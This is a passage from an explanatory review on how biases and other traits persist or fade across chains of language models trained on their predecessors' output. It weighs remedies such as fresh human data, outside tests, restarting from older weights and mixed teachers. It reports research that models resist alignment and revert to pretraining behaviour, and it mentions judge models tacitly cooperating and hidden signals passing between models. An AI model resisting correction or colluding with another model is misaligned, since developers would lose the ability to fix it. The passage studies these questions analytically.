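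The lean grew and the weights did carry over, but the experiment can't show that inheritance caused the growth, because there was no restart chain for comparison. The model also always chose the most probable next token when it wrote the training text, which by itself can turn a slight lean into a strong one. In later generations the text became so repetitive that the political labels may not have meant much. One article from the tenth generation consists largely of "the president" repeated.

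Wang and colleagues argue that the bias and the decline in quality have different causes. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, the weights of 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias, 1,033 with changes in quality, and 389 with both. If the two sets were unrelated, about 363 neurons would fall in both by chance. These correlations don't show what the neurons do, but they are a reason not to treat growing bias and general collapse as the same problem.

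### How hard it is to train a trait out

The most direct evidence on resistance to correction comes from comparing what a model learned in pretraining with what it learned in fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when they are trained further. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data together. When the model is trained on a small amount of new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning dataset, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

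In one test, researchers saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a Llama model. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Across three models and three datasets, training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how varied the answers are, as the formula for distillation shows, so some of the gap could arise because the earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers.

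A second test, closer to the question of correction, fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most examples of the first kind scored best at first, but they lost the behaviour fastest and ended up worse than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round of training directly opposed the first, so some decline was inevitable. Training on unrelated data would have better tested whether models return to their pretraining behaviour by themselves.

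*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples. According to the paper, examples whose targets differ most from the aligned model's predictions do the most to trigger the reversion. Developers might therefore protect earlier training by leaving such examples out.

If Ji and colleagues are right, how hard a trait is to remove depends on when in training it entered the model. A trait that arose in the predecessor's fine-tuning should be fairly easy to remove from a successor that copied its weights. A trait that spread through trillions of tokens of pretraining text could be much harder to remove, even if the successor started from random weights. A corrected trait might also look absent in tests and return after later fine-tuning for another purpose. These are predictions, since their experiments did not involve traits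 inherited from an earlier model.

### Fresh human data and accumulated old data

Human text can pull each model in a chain away from its predecessor's traits. Developers can add new human text in each generation or keep the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for keeping old data. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Gerstgrasser's team trained each generation on the original real data plus all the synthetic data so far, and this prevented collapse in several types of generative model.

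Researchers disagree about how general this protection is. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, cite work in which a high enough share of real data kept models stable, but also report that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. The disagreement is partly about words, because "model collapse" covers a broad range of phenomena, as Vanmassenhove notes. For example, synthetic data could make a model worse than one trained only on real text, even if models don't keep getting worse with each generation.

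Keeping old data works through the same mechanism that froze traits in the worked model. Suppose 30 of 100 human texts show a trait, and each generation adds 100 texts by a model that shows the trait as often as the whole collection does. Each batch is a smaller share of the total than the last, so the trait's frequency settles, typically within about four percentage points of 30%. If each batch replaced the previous one instead, the frequency would eventually drift to 0% or 100%.

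Accumulation therefore protects alternatives but makes correction harder. After nine generations the collection holds 1,000 texts, and adding 100 texts without the trait would lower the trait's share only from 30% to 27%. If the old texts came from a biased predecessor, accumulation would preserve that bias too.

Fresh data can do more, because they move the point where the chain settles towards whatever they contain. When Wang and colleagues mixed 10% of the original, politically balanced articles into each generation's training data, only 42% of the tenth generation's articles leaned right. Accumulating all the data gave 43%. They then started another chain from centrist articles only, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they kept 10% real data. They count this as a failure of the remedy, but the real articles were all centrist, so the worked model predicts this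 rise. A developer who wanted a different balance would need to mix in articles with that balance.

The other limit is that human text has to be independent of the predecessor. Let a share c of the k supposedly outside observations simply reflect the predecessor's trait, because people picked it up from the model. The share of the gap that survives each generation becomes

(n + ws + ck) / (n + s + k)

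If a model fully inherits a prior worth ten observations and then trains on 90 observations from its predecessor and ten from outside, the half-life is 7.3 generations when the outside text is independent of the predecessor. It rises to 15 when half of that text reflects the predecessor and to 76 when nine tenths does. Xie and Hu describe watermarks as a way to identify and filter out model-written text, but a watermark can't reveal that someone got an opinion from a chatbot and wrote it up in their own words.

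### Selection by an outside test

A test that doesn't depend on any model's preferences can remove a trait in every generation, however the trait arrived. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that a system that writes its own training data needs such a test because it cannot reliably judge those data itself. The test should depend on the real consequences of what the model produces and be hard for the model to manipulate. Running a program to see whether it works comes close to this, while asking the model whether the program looks right does not.

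They also reject a second model as the judge, arguing that the two tend to cooperate tacitly. This may be too strong, since Guo and colleagues' filters kept compositionality stable for ten generations with language models as both judges. But a judge stabilises whatever it selects for, which is a problem when the judge is the predecessor or has inherited the predecessor's preferences.

Even a judge's slight preference for its own style can make that style dominant. If a judge comparing pairs of answers picks its own style 55% of the time, the formula for repeated selection takes that style from 50% of answers to 90% in about 22 rounds. The predecessor would still shape the successor by choosing its training data, even if the successor started from fresh weights and trained only on answers that other models wrote. Using the newest model as the judge in each generation makes this worse, because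 the judge's standard then shifts along with the trait.

An outside test also corrects only what it measures. Checking whether code runs won't remove a model's fondness for owls. If the model that writes the best code also flatters users, selecting its answers for their code could even spread the flattery. Correctness in programming and mathematics is comparatively easy to test from outside, but for political balance or tone, someone has to decide what counts as a pass, so the test reflects that person's preferences.

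### Restarting from an older base

Restarting from older weights removes whatever later training added. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, traits that grew when each cycle inherited the previous cycle's weights mostly stayed level when each cycle restarted from older weights. The reference model also changed, so restarting may not account for the whole difference.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compare the two designs without that complication in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, a study of gender bias. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written professional biographies and then, for five rounds, on biographies that the latest model wrote. One chain restarted each round from the weights trained on human data, and the other continued from the previous round's weights. In half the experiments the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and in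 the other half it wrote a new one after reading three examples.

The gap in the table measures how unequally the model recognises the occupations of men and women. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option questions, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Synthetic biographies | Weights | Gender gap after five rounds | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 13.2 | 42.1% |
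| Continued from human openings | Restarted | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Continued from human openings | Carried over | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Written after three examples | Restarted | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Written after three examples | Carried over | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly reduces the growth of bias. The gap is only weak evidence for this. With human openings, it ended 1.5 points higher in the carried-over chain than in the restarted one, but the two chains already differed by 1.7 points in the first round, when both follow the same procedure as they describe it. The difference is clearer on a separate test of gender stereotypes, where the bias score rose from 0.51 to 1.02 in the carried-over chain and to 0.66 in the restarted one.

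In the last row, the gender gap almost returned to its starting value, but the model's MMLU score had fallen to chance and its accuracy on occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that recognises fewer occupations has less room for a gender gap, so the smaller gap is not evidence of recovery. The more consistent benefit of restarting in this experiment was that the models kept more of their general knowledge.

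Restarting from an older base does not remove traits that base already had, or traits that return through the training text. In this experiment, the gap grew in both restart chains too. A developer who wants to stop a trait from being passed on would therefore have to start from a base that predates it and also change the training data.

### Several unrelated teachers

A successor can learn from several models with different histories instead of from one predecessor. If five teachers contribute equally, and one shows a trait in 90% of its answers while the others each show it in 10% of theirs, the trait appears in 26% of the combined data. Hidden signals in number sequences should weaken further because they mostly fail to pass between models with different initial weights.

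The protection depends on how unrelated the teachers are. Models from different companies were trained on much of the same web text, and some of them learned from one another's output. Whatever all five share passes through the mixture at full strength. Conmy's experiments also showed that censorship and a tendency to despair can pass between model families through ordinary answers.

Mixing teachers can also strengthen a trait instead of diluting it. In Kenny Smith's simulations, learners who treated several speakers as one exaggerated the majority, so a trait shared by most of the teachers could be stronger in the successor than in any of them. The evidence about mixed teachers is mostly indirect. Xie and Hu leave whether traits persist over repeated distillation to future research, and the chains that tracked the owl preference used a single base model.

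### Rewriting the intended behaviour

Developers can also change the behavior they train models towards. In 2024, for example, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and it has revised the document several times since.

Such a revision can interrupt a chain because it comes from people and need not resemble anything the predecessor did. In the worked model, it changes q, the rate at which a trait appears in outside data, and in preference training it changes the reward. People can also use it to reverse a trait on purpose, whereas fresh human text only moves the model towards what people already write.

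A new document changes a model's weights only through training, so its effect depends on how much training is based on it and on who turns it into examples and grades. If the predecessor does that work, its interpretation of the document becomes part of the successor's training. The document also doesn't cover traits that nobody has noticed. Such revisions show how a developer can redirect a chain of models, but they are not evidence that any inherited trait has disappeared.

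### Whether forgetting is desirable

A chain of models that forgets inherited traits loses good ones as well as bad ones. The same formulas apply to a habit of flattering users and a habit of refusing to help with dangerous requests. Ji and colleagues mainly worry that safety training disappears too easily, and their experiments support this. From that point of view, low resistance to correction is a weakness, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the behaviour its developer wanted.

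Qiu and colleagues worry that a system that faithfully preserved the common opinion of its time would preserve that opinion's errors too. They give belief in an Earth-centred universe and acceptance of slavery as examples of errors that whole societies once held. Falahati and colleagues add that some disagreement between developers and the public may be necessary to keep outputs varied.

The conflict is manageable for traits that a developer can measure. The developer can start from fresh weights and train the wanted traits in again, or keep the old weights and train the unwanted traits out. Starting fresh takes more training, and correction works only if resistance to it is low, but the developer can check the result either way.

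The choice between carrying weights over and restarting from an older base matters more for traits that nobody measures. Carrying weights over keeps all of these traits, while restarting discards those that arose since the older base, including useful habits that nobody recorded. Inheritance has an advantage here if the predecessor has been widely used, because its users will have exposed many of its serious faults. That advantage is smallest for mistaken beliefs, since users who have come to share them are unlikely to report them.
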